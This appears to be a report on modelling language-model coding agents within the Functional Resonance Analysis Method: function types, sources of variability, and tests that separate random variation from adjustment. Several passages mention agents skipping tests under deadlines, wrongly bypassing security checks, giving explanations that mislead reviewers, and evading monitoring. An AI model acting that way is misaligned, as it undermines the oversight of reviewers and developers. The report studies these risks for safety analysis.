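# Language-model agents as adaptive performers in the Functional Resonance Analysis Method

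## Background: how FRAM describes work and what an agent adds

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of modelling how people, organisations and machines get work done together. An analyst breaks an activity into functions, records how the result of one function feeds into others, and asks how ordinary differences in performance might combine into good or bad outcomes. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published the first version in 2004 as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. The name changed after users concluded at early meetings that it was a method rather than a model, and that it suited complex work in general as well as accidents. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and reviews 193 documents on the method, selected from 1,760 search results. Aviation was by far the most common subject, and healthcare also received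 considerable attention.

In a cockpit or a hospital ward, people improvise and machines mostly do what their designers intended. The division is less clear in a software team in 2026, where a language-model agent does part of the work. The agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, reads the results and acts again. It is a machine, but when one route to a goal fails it may try another, as FRAM expects people to do. When Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a coding agent at a generic AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they had to override the method's assumption that technology varies little. The analyst has to decide how to describe the agent, and whether to interpret its changes of course in the same way as a nurse's or a pilot's.

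### Success and failure from the same source

FRAM belongs to resilience engineering, a school of safety research that starts from the observation that operations succeed far more often than they fail. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, it succeeds 9,999 times, but safety departments mostly study the one failure. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call this habit Safety-I. Its practitioners treat a system as either working or malfunctioning, look for the part that failed, and tend to see people as a hazard because people are the most variable part. Safety-II begins with the 9,999 successes and attributes them to people adjusting what they did to the conditions they met.

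If that is right, a manager who eliminates adjustment in order to prevent failures also removes a cause of success. Hollnagel and his co-authors want to combine this approach with the older one, which they think still works for many adverse events. They offer their claim as a premise about complex work, not as a measured result, so an analyst has to find out how far it holds in the activity being studied.

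*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) defines adaptive capacity as the potential for adjusting patterns of activity to handle future changes in events, opportunities and disruptions. A system has this potential before a surprise occurs, and uses it to change how it works when events fall outside its preparations. Adaptive capacity also includes the ability to judge that the present plan still fits, so a team that follows its procedure all day may have plenty of it, and frequent changes of plan don't necessarily indicate more.

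Woods holds that plans, procedures and automation always fall short somewhere, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. Somebody then has to work outside the standard plan. Woods considers this a fundamentally human capability, however much technology supports it. He wrote this in 2018, before today's agents were in use, so it cannot settle what an agent contributes, but it shows how firmly the field attributed adaptation to people.

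### Four principles

FRAM turns this outlook into four principles, which *A brief Guide on how to use the FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2018) sets out before any instructions for drawing a model.

The principle of equivalence is that things go well and go badly in much the same way. An accident therefore needs no special kind of cause, and the analyst should understand how the activity goes on an ordinary day before asking what happened on the day of an accident. The principle of approximate adjustments explains this equivalence. No one can specify work in full detail, so those who do it keep adjusting it to the time, tools and information they have and the interruptions they face. Because resources are limited and conditions uncertain, these adjustments are approximate, but they are usually close enough.

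According to the principle of emergence, the variability of a single function is rarely large enough to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction, but several functions can vary together and produce a disproportionately large effect. The principle of functional resonance describes this combination by analogy with physics, where small forces repeated at the right frequency can shake a structure apart. In a FRAM model, variability in one function may dampen or amplify variability in another. Functional resonance is the noticeable variability that emerges from the unintended interaction of many small, everyday variations.

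Hollnagel distinguishes functional resonance from stochastic resonance, in which random noise lifts a weak signal over a threshold. Functional resonance follows from how the system works, and people respond to unexpected situations and to one another with some regularity. The distinction needs more care with an agent, because some differences between its runs may be closer to noise than to a response.

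The principle of approximate adjustments applies to "individuals, groups, and organisations", according to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a short statement on the method's website. Machines are not on the list. One reason Hollnagel gives for why work cannot be specified in full is that neither humans nor organisations are machines. The assumption that only people and organisations adjust caused few problems when the machines were pumps and autopilots. It is harder to maintain for a language-model agent, which also receives an incomplete specification and has to fill the gaps.

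### Functions, aspects and couplings

The analysis has four steps. The analyst identifies and describes the functions, characterises how the output of each might vary, and looks for places where that variability could combine. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to monitor and manage the variability, by damping what leads to bad results and strengthening what leads to good ones.

A function is an activity that produces a result, named with a verb phrase such as "to diagnose a patient" or "to start a pump". The phrase states what needs doing and leaves open how and by what means. Hollnagel's guide allows for functions that a technical system performs by itself and gives an "intelligent" assistant as an example, so the notation allows for agents. The method also labels functions as human, technological or organisational, each with its own default for variability. Hollnagel advises starting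 with perhaps four to six main functions, in any order, and covering the breadth of the activity before the depth.

Up to six aspects describe each function. Hollnagel illustrates them with the preparation of cup noodles, which is simple enough to show all six.

| Aspect | What it describes | Example from the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what the function transforms | Noodles under boiling water, which start the wait |
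| Output | The result of the function | Tender noodles |
| Precondition | A state that must hold before the function begins, but does not start it | A half-open lid, before anyone pours |
| Resource | Something the function needs or consumes while it runs | A clock or timer for the wait |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | The filling guidance on the lid |
| Time | Limits of duration, order or deadline | Two to three minutes |

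The analyst need not fill in all six aspects for every function, but a model with only Inputs and Outputs is just a flow chart. Whatever serves as an Input, Precondition, Resource, Control or Time for one function must be the Output of another. In the noodle model, the waiting time of two to three minutes has no source at first, so Hollnagel adds a function, "to read the instructions", to supply it. Following this rule often reveals work that everyone had taken for granted.

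When the Output of one function appears as an aspect of another, the two are coupled. These couplings follow from the descriptions of the functions, so the analyst does not draw them separately. One Output can feed several functions, each of which may also depend on other Outputs. The couplings in the general model are potential. An instantiation applies the model to a particular situation and contains only the couplings that take effect there. Hollnagel insists that analysts look for resonance in an instantiation, because only then can they say which variability to expect.

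A model built this way could grow without end, so FRAM distinguishes foreground from background functions. A foreground function is one whose variability may affect the outcome under study. A background function is one that the analyst assumes is constant for the duration of the activity, and the model does not extend beyond it. A written instruction, for example, may be wrong and still count as constant if it does not change while someone follows it. Whether a function is foreground or background also depends on the time span studied. Carlucci and colleagues treat the setting of policies and permissions for their coding agent as a background function because it is stable over a single coding task. People do revise such policies over months, so an analyst who studies that longer period has to reconsider the choice.

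### Work as people imagine it and work as they do it

A FRAM model should ideally describe work-as-done, which is the activity as it really happens, with its shortages and compromises. Work-as-imagined is the activity as a procedure describes it, or as a manager or designer pictures it. *A FRAM GLOSSARY* makes the same distinction, using "task" for work-as-imagined and "activity" for work-as-done. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, includes both terms in its guidance on the method. According to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), work-as-imagined is always wrong to some degree because it simplifies, and work-as-done is mostly impossible to prescribe precisely.

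The difference determines where the evidence must come from. Hollnagel regards the people who do the work as the best source on it, and suggests interviewing them at their workplace about matters such as how they adjust to different conditions and what they do when a resource is missing. A developer who works alongside an agent can answer those questions about their own part. For the agent's part, the analyst needs some other record of what it did, and cannot simply treat the agent's account of itself as a colleague's testimony. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, without interviews or operational data, and say that their model therefore shows work-as-imagined.

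According to ICAO, FRAM's drawbacks include that it takes a lot of time, even for practised users, and needs detailed information about the system before the analysis starts. Its diagrams also need explanation.

### Where variability comes from

FRAM focuses on variability in the Output of a function. Differences in how the function is performed are in principle unimportant if the Output stays the same. In the simple form of the description, an Output can arrive too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on what the next function needs. A precise Output meets those needs, an acceptable one is usable after some adjustment, and an imprecise one needs checking or interpretation, which takes time and resources in the next function.

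Hollnagel gives three reasons why an Output might vary. Internal variability arises in the function itself, as when a tired nurse works more slowly. External variability comes from the conditions around it, such as pressure from colleagues or a badly maintained instrument. Upstream variability comes through the couplings, when an earlier function delivers something late or imprecise. Hollnagel considers upstream variability the main kind, and it is the basis of functional resonance.

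The three often occur together, and the standard method does not measure how much each contributes. It remains more qualitative than quantitative, which Hollnagel attributes mostly to the lack of a generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. ICAO notes that extensions now allow quantification, including by Monte Carlo simulation (repeated runs with randomly drawn values), but warns that the figures can be hard to obtain and to compare with those of other methods.

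### Why a nurse may give a drug before the prescription

In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) modelled how staff order, prepare and give drugs by drip or pump in a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital. Clinicians from the unit and specialists in safety, IT and human factors met roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019. Their model has 38 functions. Variability was highest in ordering the medication, administering it, and the double check by a second nurse.

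In the standard procedure, a doctor writes a prescription and a nurse then gives the drug. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and write it down afterwards. If a continuous infusion is about to run out while the doctor is away, a nurse may also keep it going in anticipation of a new order. Both departures create further work, because somebody must then make sure that the prescription follows. For a high-risk drug, two nurses should hear the spoken order.

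Administration varies because of physical limits. A very sick patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions, with a limited number of places to connect them and with drugs that must not share a line. Nurses cannot give everything at the same time, so they rank the drugs, sometimes run one through faster than normal to make room, and sometimes use an access point in poor condition because delaying an urgent drug would be worse.

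The double check brings two rules into conflict, because nurses should not leave their own patient but should also go to check a colleague's infusion. They resolve the conflict by judging the risk. They tend to check an unfamiliar or dangerous drug thoroughly, but when an experienced nurse is giving a low-risk drug, they may confirm it briefly, check it after the event, or not check it at all.

Furniss and colleagues deliberately did not sort these practices into wanted and unwanted. They conclude that variability is necessary where a contradiction in the system cannot easily be resolved, because the work would otherwise stop. They therefore warn designers that software that refused to release any drug without a written prescription would match work-as-imagined perfectly but could be disastrous in an urgent case.

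The study gives a reason for each departure, which an analyst needs before calling something an adjustment. For example, the nurse who hangs a bag early is responding to a condition (no doctor, an infusion about to end) to meet a goal. The study does not establish that the adjustments were safe on balance. It covers one unit, the authors were also the participants, and they deliberately left conventional failure modes out of the analysis.

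### What the agent brings into the model

By late 2026, the companies that build the most advanced models use agents to write code, conduct autonomous research and manage infrastructure, which are the uses Carlucci and colleagues describe. In one coding session, an agent can reason about a task, write the code, run tools on it and revise the result before a developer submits the change for review.

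In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out a FRAM analysis and found weaknesses in the work of both. This report instead treats the language model as one of the performers whose work the analyst describes.

All three sources of variability apply to a language-model agent. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ, which is internal variability. A missing permission or a tool that times out causes external variability. A vague request from the developer causes upstream variability, and the agent's code can do the same for whoever reviews it. FRAM can record all of this without new notation, but it offers no ready way to tell whether a given difference was a response to conditions, as it was with the nurse, or would have appeared anyway.

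Woods (2025) doubts that machines read their conditions well. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides for a seminar in Norway, returns to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world, so it may cause harm by doing what would be right if the model were accurate. The loop in a language-model agent partly addresses this worry, because an error message or a failed test gives the agent information about the actual world, and the agent can change its plan in response. But the agent learns only from the results it reads, and a passing test gives it no information about conditions nobody thought to test.

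FRAM is also limited in the kind of agent it can describe. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the method assumes variability comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that changed its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption, and they limited their analysis to patterns that require no such intent.

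## Choosing a function type for an agent

An analyst who adds a language-model agent to a FRAM model has to label its functions as human, technological or organisational. Hollnagel took these types from a long-standing division in safety studies and keeps them mainly for practical rather than theoretical reasons. The label matters because each type has a default assumption about how performance varies, which influences where the analyst looks for variability and which explanations come to mind.

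### Three types and their defaults

Hollnagel describes variability by its frequency (how quickly performance changes) and its amplitude (how large the differences are, for better or worse). Individuals and small groups perform human functions, which by default vary with high frequency and large amplitude because people react promptly to changes and especially to one another. Groups with an explicit division of work, sometimes very large ones, perform organisational functions, which by default vary with low frequency and large amplitude.

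Machines, which usually include information technology, perform technological functions. Designers intend them to be predictable and reliable, so the default is no significant variability "unless there is reason to believe otherwise".

Hollnagel also lists typical causes of variability for each type.

| Type | Internal causes | External causes |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Inner workings too complicated for anyone to know fully; physical wear | Poor maintenance, unsuitable operating conditions, faulty sensors, overloading, misuse |
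| Human | Fatigue, stress, illness, time of day; personality, cognitive style, biased judgement | Peer pressure, unspoken norms, organisational expectations and standards, commercial considerations |
| Organisational | Quality of communication, authority gradient, culture, organisational memory | Customers, regulators, commercial pressure, supply of resources and spare parts, weather |

Every cause in the technological row is a defect or limitation: neglect, overload, misuse, wear, or inner workings that nobody fully understands. None is a change that the machine makes to reach its goal under difficult conditions. Suppose a coding agent cannot download a software package and rewrites the program to do without it. The missing package is an external condition, but the list has no entry for the rewriting. Hollnagel's remark about poorly understood inner workings clearly applies to software and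 fits a language model well. It explains why an analyst has trouble predicting the agent, but not whether the agent was responding to anything.

Fatigue and peer pressure, both in the human row, change what people do without necessarily serving the goal of the work, so this row is not a list of purposeful adjustments either. FRAM accounts for adjustment in its reason for the default, which is that people react to changes, and in the principle of approximate adjustments. An earlier list was more explicit about adjustment: according to *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009), a set of informal notes from a workshop in France, Hollnagel's opening talk named six factors that influence variability, one of which was ingenuity and creativity. The notes also record an observation from a later session that a function carried out by a computer has little flexibility.

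The types also differ in when potential variability becomes actual. Analysts assume that a technological function's variability stays latent while operating conditions are nominal, meaning within the range the designers planned for. They assume that the variability of human and organisational functions appears unless working conditions are absolutely ideal. Analysts look for resonance only among actual variability, so they disregard a technological function's variability when conditions are nominal. The technological type therefore fits an agent poorly, because an agent may write a sound change on one run and a faulty one on the next while every server, permission and tool is in order.

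### Varying and adjusting are different things

The stability default concerns how much a machine varies, whereas the adjustment premise concerns why performance varies. The premise is that individuals, groups and organisations keep work going by adjusting it to the conditions they meet. SSM (2013), a report for Sweden's radiation safety authority on merging the organisations of two nuclear reactors, contains a strong version of this premise. According to the report, the human contribution to resilience is crucial, and there would be many more accidents and incidents if people followed rules rigidly whenever something unexpected happened.

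An analyst can drop the default assumption that a machine is stable without assuming that it adapts. A faulty sensor, for example, may vary a great deal without adjusting to anything. Conversely, an agent could work around every obstacle and still deliver the same precise Output on time. Because FRAM focuses on the Output, the FRAM model would then show no variability.

Hollnagel's wording allows the override, so a variable machine is compatible with the method. The premise is harder to judge. It does not exclude adjustment by machines, but Hollnagel contrasts machines with those who adjust, which makes sense only if machines do what their designers specified.

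*A FRAM GLOSSARY* makes a stronger assumption, the bimodal principle, which holds that a technological component either functions or has failed. People and organisations are multi-modal, meaning that their performance varies but they never fail completely, and a person cannot be replaced like a part. The glossary acknowledges that the principle may become blurred in systems that have many components or depend on software, since these can freeze briefly or drift slowly. It still keeps the principle, on the grounds that each component is bimodal and only our ability to describe the whole system is limited.

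As with any component, the service that runs an agent's model can go down, and an operator can stop the agent or replace it with a newer version. While the agent runs, though, the quality of its work varies by degrees. The processors underneath are all working even when the agent writes a bad change, so the analyst learns nothing about the Output from whether they work.

FRAM's functions, aspects and couplings apply to agents as they do to anything else, but its defaults for each function type do not. The analyst therefore can't use an agent's type to decide how to explain its behaviour. When a nurse departs from procedure, a FRAM analyst looks for the condition that made the departure sensible, whereas a pump's departure from its setting prompts a search for a fault. Either explanation could be right for an agent, and the analyst can choose between them only with evidence that distinguishes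 adjustment from random variation.

### What the label changes in the software

The FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV) is a free program for drawing FRAM models. In *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)*, Hollnagel and Hill (2020) describe a field that sets a function's type to undefined, Technological, Human or Organisational. The analyst must choose one of the last three before entering any variability. The upper part of the pane that then opens summarises the internal and external causes of variability for that type, purely as a memory aid. Below this, the analyst marks the timing and precision of the Output, guided by a short text for each option that also depends on the type. Any mark that indicates variability adds a wave symbol to the function.

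The function type changes little besides these prompts. The same marks are available for every type, so an analyst can label an agent Technological and still mark its Output as imprecise. The program works out the couplings and background functions from the aspects alone. However, an analyst who has just read prompts about maintenance and faulty instruments may not think to ask how a vague request changes what the agent does.

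Analysts who would rather not choose a type can set it back to undefined, but the agent will then look just like a stable one in the diagram. The change cancels the marks and removes the wave, and a function that an analyst has examined and found punctual and precise has no wave either.

The pane has no fields for frequency, amplitude, or the causes that apply in the particular case. The analyst can write these in the free-text Description, where Hollnagel also recommends recording who performs the function.

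### Functions without regard to who performs them

A function's type can record who performs the function or how the function behaves. These went together for pumps and nurses, so analysts never had to choose between them. One account of the method, in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), classifies activities by performer and treats anything done by existing systems or the system under development as technological. By that rule, a coding agent is technological however it behaves. If the type instead stands for a pattern of variability, the same agent is closer to human.

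David Slater, who works on quantitative extensions of FRAM, puts much less weight on the performer. *Propagation of Variability in Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Slater, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes a FRAM model as a system of interacting, interdependent functions that is "agent agnostic", where "agent" means whoever or whatever acts. Each function has a method that describes its inner workings, including a production rule for how it generates its Outputs. In principle, an analyst could write such a rule for a nurse, a pump or a language model.

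Slater (2025), in *The FRAM Function as a Turing Machine*, develops the idea by comparing a function with an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between internal states. Five elements define it:

A = (I, O, S, λ, δ)

I is the set of inputs, O the set of outputs and S the set of internal states. From the current state and input, the rule λ: S × I → S gives the next state and δ: S × I → O gives the output. FRAM's Input and Output correspond to I and O. The state corresponds to the processing inside the function, which Precondition, Resource, Control and Time influence.

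Under fixed rules, the same state and input always give the same output, but a language-model agent that picks its words partly at random can write two different programs from the same request and files. To make the comparison fit such an agent, the analyst has to either count the random draws as part of the state or let δ return a probability for each possible output instead of a single output.

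Although people and machines share a notation, Slater does not infer that they perform alike. An automaton leaves out how people adapt to context, and using one description for both can make machines seem to have adaptability they do not inherently have. In *Quantifying human factors in complex sociotechnical systems using the FRAM*, Slater and Hill write that human functions can adapt to variability, an ability "not normally found (unless designed in)" in technological ones. The exception applies to today's agents, whose developers build in the ability to try another route. The notation does not show how well an agent uses that ability.

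As an alternative to the automaton, Slater quotes a definition of a cognitive system that Hollnagel and David Woods published in 1983, some two decades before FRAM. Such a system's behaviour is goal-oriented, based on symbol manipulation and guided by heuristic knowledge of the world. The system is adaptive and can view a problem in more than one way. It also has knowledge about itself and its environment, which it uses to plan and modify its actions, but the definition does not require it to be human.

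A coding agent meets much of Hollnagel and Woods's definition of a cognitive system. It works towards a task, brings extensive practical knowledge from its training, and may change its plan when a test fails. Whether a neural network manipulates symbols in their sense is debatable. The hardest requirement to verify is that the agent has knowledge about itself and its environment. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent may genuinely but wrongly judge a security check redundant, in which case its plan rests on a mistaken understanding of its situation.

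The definition is a good answer to the argument that an agent cannot adjust because it is a machine. But it does not show that a particular agent adjusts well or how much its Output will vary, so an analyst cannot choose the function type from the definition alone.

The analyst can keep the agent as a technological function and override its default variability, classify it as human, add a fourth type, or omit the type and describe the variability directly. The organisational type suits even a large team of agents poorly, because the slow change assumed for that type is based on groups of people.

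### Technological, with the default overridden

This is the easiest choice. It describes the performer accurately and uses an exception that Hollnagel already provides, and Carlucci and colleagues made the same choice for their coding agent. The technological prompts are also more useful than they look, because agents are affected by overloading, misuse and unsuitable operating conditions, such as a badly configured sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent runs).

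The override corrects only the amount of variability. The analyst also has to drop the assumption that variability stays latent under nominal conditions and add the causes missing from the technological list. An analyst who corrects only the amount will tend to treat each departure from the expected route as a malfunction and recommend restricting the agent until the departures stop. The warning by Furniss and colleagues about prescription software also applies here.

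An override is also easy to miss. Unless the Description explains the exception, a colleague who reuses the model a year later may assume from the label "Technological" that the usual default applies.

### Human

The human function type matches how much an agent's performance varies. Carlucci and colleagues describe the agent's variability as human-like, with high frequency, high amplitude and a dependence on context. An analyst who uses this type will expect variability on an ordinary day and look for the reasons behind it, as analysts are meant to do for people in FRAM.

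The causes of human variability fit an agent much less well. An agent has no body to tire and no daily rhythm. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it also works at machine speed and scale, without the social accountability and situational awareness that limit human variability. The lack of social accountability affects the model because Hollnagel counts social expectations, including what people imagine others expect of them, as a form of Control. Nurses bring some of that control to work, but for an agent somebody has to provide a substitute through instructions, permissions or review. An analyst who thinks of the agent as a person may forget to ask who provides it.

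Showing a coding agent and a reviewing agent as two human functions can also lead an analyst to overestimate how independent the review is. Two nurses who check the same infusion have different experience and habits, so one may catch what the other misses. Carlucci and colleagues raise the concern that a language model reviewing another model's code may have similar blind spots, so both may miss the same weakness.

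Slater warns against crediting a machine with abilities it lacks, and this is probably the most common error. An analyst who expects a sensible reason for an agent's behaviour will usually find one, and can then mistake a change of course that came from a random draw for good judgement.

### A fourth type

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may benefit from a formal extension for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human. A new type could have its own list of causes of variability, such as random sampling, the wording of instructions, the files the agent reads and changes in model version. Analysts would no longer need to remember an exception, and could compare their FRAM models more easily.

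A function type is useful when its members are similar enough for a shared default to save work, and agents may not be. The Output of an agent that fills in a fixed form with read-only access has little in common with that of an agent that spends hours rewriting a codebase. A new model version can also change the pattern of an agent's Output, so any default would need a date and regular revision. Carlucci and colleagues propose the extension but don't say what its default should be. The likely mistake is to apply findings about a well-studied agent to an unfamiliar one because both have the same label.

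A fourth type would also leave open how to handle joint work. *A FRAM GLOSSARY* includes functions that a technological system performs together with people, which it calls interactive functions or coagency. A developer and an agent who write a program together fit this description. A label for the agent's part is useful only after the analyst has decided whether to split their work into separate functions.

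### No type, and a direct description

The remaining option follows most naturally from Slater's view, and some FRAM practice has moved towards it. ICAO describes the three types as those "originally" identified, and adds that analysts can use metadata to define the behaviour of functions more precisely in numbers. Saurin and Patriarca have devised a taxonomy of interactions for use with FRAM that has nine criteria, including the nature of the agents, waiting time, visibility and degree of coupling. For each criterion, the analyst describes the interaction and, where applicable, how variable it is, so the analysis includes the performer's identity but does not let it determine the result.

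Analysts can also score variability. ÉTS's *Combining Functional Resonance Analysis Method with Fuzzy Logic* describes a scheme in which they rate eleven performance conditions from zero to ten. Fuzzy-logic rules, which allow a condition to belong partly to one category and partly to another, then turn the ratings into a figure for the function's internal variability. The final indicator for the Output runs from 0 to 1.5, where 1 means no variability, lower values mean negative variability and higher values mean positive variability.

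A single number would leave out much of what an analyst needs to know about an agent. An agent's performance varies quickly and widely from run to run, as human performance does. When the company replaces the underlying model, performance may change abruptly after months of the same overall pattern, which is more like the effect of a reorganisation. When the service fails, the agent stops. A written profile can describe all of this, whereas each of the existing function types covers only part of it.

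Without a default, the analyst needs evidence for every entry, and the types exist largely to avoid that work. General lists of performance conditions may not help much. According to *FRAM 2009 Impressions*, participants at the 2009 workshop asked whether functions should be sensitive to the human, technological and organisational distinction at all, but they also doubted that such conditions alone could capture variability across functions from technical to organisational. A presentation on aircraft tailstrikes reported that the ratings came out very binary.

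Analysts who take this option can mislead readers by leaving fields blank, since a reader may take a blank to mean stability. Leaving the performer out of the description would also hide the fact that one language model performs several functions and may make the same mistake in each.

The direct profile is worth the effort for an agent whose variability could affect the outcome, because the standard types conflict on what the analyst most needs to know. An FMV user still has to choose a type, and "Technological" is the safest entry if it records only who performs the function and the Description contains the override and the profile. The unmodified default is reasonable for an agent with a narrow task if someone has watched its Output long enough to know that it stays precise.

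### A profile for one coding function

The table gives such a profile for "to generate and execute code changes", the agent's function in the model by Carlucci and colleagues. Most entries come from their account, which is based on public documents, so an analyst studying a real team would replace them with observations.

| Entry | Description |
|---|---|
| Performer | A language-model agent and the environment in which it runs (technological, default overridden) |
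| Internal sources | Limits of the model's ability, random sampling, a tendency to be helpful at the expense of caution, possible conflict between training objectives and security goals |
| External and upstream sources | Quality of the developer's request, the standing instructions, the sandbox settings and the existing code |
| Frequency | High from run to run, with a possible jump in the whole pattern when the model changes |
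| Amplitude | Large, from correct and well-structured code to subtly wrong code whose security defects look like reasonable design choices |
| What it responds to | Instructions, approvals and refusals, error messages, test results and the files it reads |
| Who would notice | The developer, if they read the code before approving it; automated tests, for known kinds of defect; the human reviewer, whom the agent's explanation may mislead; the monitoring team, often only after the session |

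The entry on what the agent responds to records what information reaches it. The analyst has to establish separately whether a particular change of course was a response to that information. The entry also shows what the agent will miss. If the team agrees in a meeting to leave one part of the program alone until Friday, and nobody writes this down where the agent will read it, the agent cannot adjust to the decision. A human developer might remember the meeting or ask a colleague.

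Standard FRAM descriptions have no entry for who would notice a defect. One belongs here because a reviewer can easily accept imprecise code as precise, and downstream functions then use it as if the Output had been good. A nurse who gives a drug early usually knows that a prescription is still missing and can tell someone. An agent that has wrongly judged a security check to be redundant, however, will not report a problem, and its explanation may persuade the reviewer that there is none.

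In the FMV, the function would be marked "imprecise" and show a wave symbol, since some of its Output needs checking before anyone can rely on it. Timing is harder to classify. The code usually arrives quickly, which an analyst would normally record as "on time", but Carlucci and colleagues argue that very fast output can make developers and reviewers feel less need to examine it closely. If the code arrives faster than people can check it, "too early" fits better, and the Description should explain why.

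## Telling random variation from adjustment

Suppose a coding agent normally runs a project's full test suite before it submits a code change, but runs only a few of the tests on the day of a release deadline. It may have skipped tests because of the deadline, in which case this could be a performance adjustment, a change in behavior that responds to conditions and serves a goal. Or it may skip tests now and then regardless of deadlines, which would be stochastic variation, the differences between runs that remain when the task and conditions are the same. The log of a single run looks much the same in both cases, so the analyst needs more runs under carefully chosen conditions.

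### Where differences between runs come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token, often by a random draw. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less random.

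Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing the request. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%.

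An unusual draw may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but an agent acts on what it writes. If the draw leads the agent to escalate the case instead of looking up the order, it gets a different result to read at the next step and may follow a different path for the rest of the run.

Sampling is only one source of such differences. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list.

| Source | What differs between runs | What an analyst can hold fixed |
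|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The token drawn from the same probabilities | The temperature and, where the provider allows it, the random seed |
| Serving infrastructure | Small numerical differences in the scores; the model version | Little in a hosted service, more on the team's own computers |
| Accumulated state | Conversation history, memory, retrieved files, available tools | A saved copy of everything the model reads |
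| Surrounding program | Retries, timeouts, rules for turning text into actions | Software versions and settings |
| Tool results | Live data, changing files, the clock, people's replies | Snapshots and recorded responses |

A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the scores the model gives to tokens. At a temperature of zero, the decoder takes the most probable token, but if two tokens are almost tied, a slight change in scores can reverse their order. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, or keep a web page or database from changing.

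Hydari and Iqbal also point out that a sampled run is repeatable in principle. The same inputs, software, hardware behaviour and sequence of pseudo-random numbers give the same output. Whether a difference counts as random therefore depends on what the analyst has recorded. If a package server timed out in three of twenty runs and nobody logged it, the agent's response to the timeout will look like noise. An analyst who calls a difference stochastic can claim only that it remained when the known conditions were held fixed.

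Conditions and random draws also affect an agent's output at different points. A message about a deadline in the model's input changes the probabilities of later tokens, and a random draw then selects each token using those probabilities. Both affect any single action, but an analyst can use many runs to estimate how much each contributes.

### Why the resonance is functional

Resonance in FRAM is called functional rather than stochastic because the adjustments that coincide follow regular patterns, unlike noise. This difference affects a model's predictions. Suppose the coding agent skips tests in 10% of sessions with ample time and 70% of sessions with a deadline. The human reviewer skims the code equally often in the same conditions, and half of all sessions have a deadline. Overall, each happens in 40% of sessions. An analyst who treated them as independent random events would expect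 both in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of sessions. But the deadline affects both the agent and the reviewer, so the two events coincide in 1% of sessions with ample time and 49% of sessions with a deadline, or 25% overall. Removing the deadlines would reduce this to 1%, but would have no effect if the agent and the reviewer varied at random.

Random variation belongs in the description of a function's Output, as a range or probability that applies in every instantiation, while an adjustment belongs in the couplings between functions. If an agent adjusts to a deadline, for example, the analyst models the deadline as a Time aspect of the agent's function and as the Output of another function, such as "to schedule the release". The analyst then compares an instantiation that has a deadline with one that doesn't.

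People also cope differently with random variation and adjustment. Hollnagel expects that in a stable workplace, people's adjustments and the variability around them eventually come to match each other. A reviewer can learn that the agent tends to skip slow tests before a release, and can check for skipped tests then. If the agent skips tests at random, the reviewer can learn how often it happens but not when, and has to check every change.

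### A test in three steps

An analyst can separate the two kinds of variation as follows.

1. Repeat the run under fixed conditions, to see how much the behaviour varies anyway.
2. Change one condition and repeat the runs, to see whether the behaviour changes by more than that.
3. Check whether the change serves the goal of the work, and whether it reverses when the pressure is removed.

The first step shows random variation, and the second shows whether the agent responds to the condition. A response is good evidence of adjustment only if it also passes the third step.

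### Repeating the run

Each run should start from the same copy of the code, with the same request, permissions, model version and recorded tool results, and with no memory of the previous run. The temperature should stay at the team's normal setting. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds for tracing the cause of a difference, but fixed-seed runs do not show how much the agent varies in ordinary use.

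The number of runs depends on how common the behaviour is. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, use the standard formula

n = Z²p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the share of runs that take a given path, E is the margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If half the runs take the path, a margin of five percentage points requires about 385 runs. To be 95% sure of seeing a path at least once, the analyst needs enough runs that (1 − p)ⁿ falls below 0.05. For a path that one run in twenty takes, that means 59 runs. A batch of 20 would miss it more than a third of the time, so a small experiment can reveal a large change in a common behaviour but says little about rare shortcuts.

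Fournier and colleagues ran a toy three-agent calculator 290 times on the same formula. One agent, the manager, was supposed to delegate the arithmetic, but in most runs it used the arithmetic tools itself. This happened often enough to be a regular feature of the system, but an analyst who had seen only one run could easily have taken it for a fluke. Fournier and colleagues also separate the branches that the developer's instructions call for from those that the instructions don't mention. This compares the system's behavior with work-as-imagined, but it doesn't identify adjustments, because a sensible response to an obstacle may well be something the developer never thought of.

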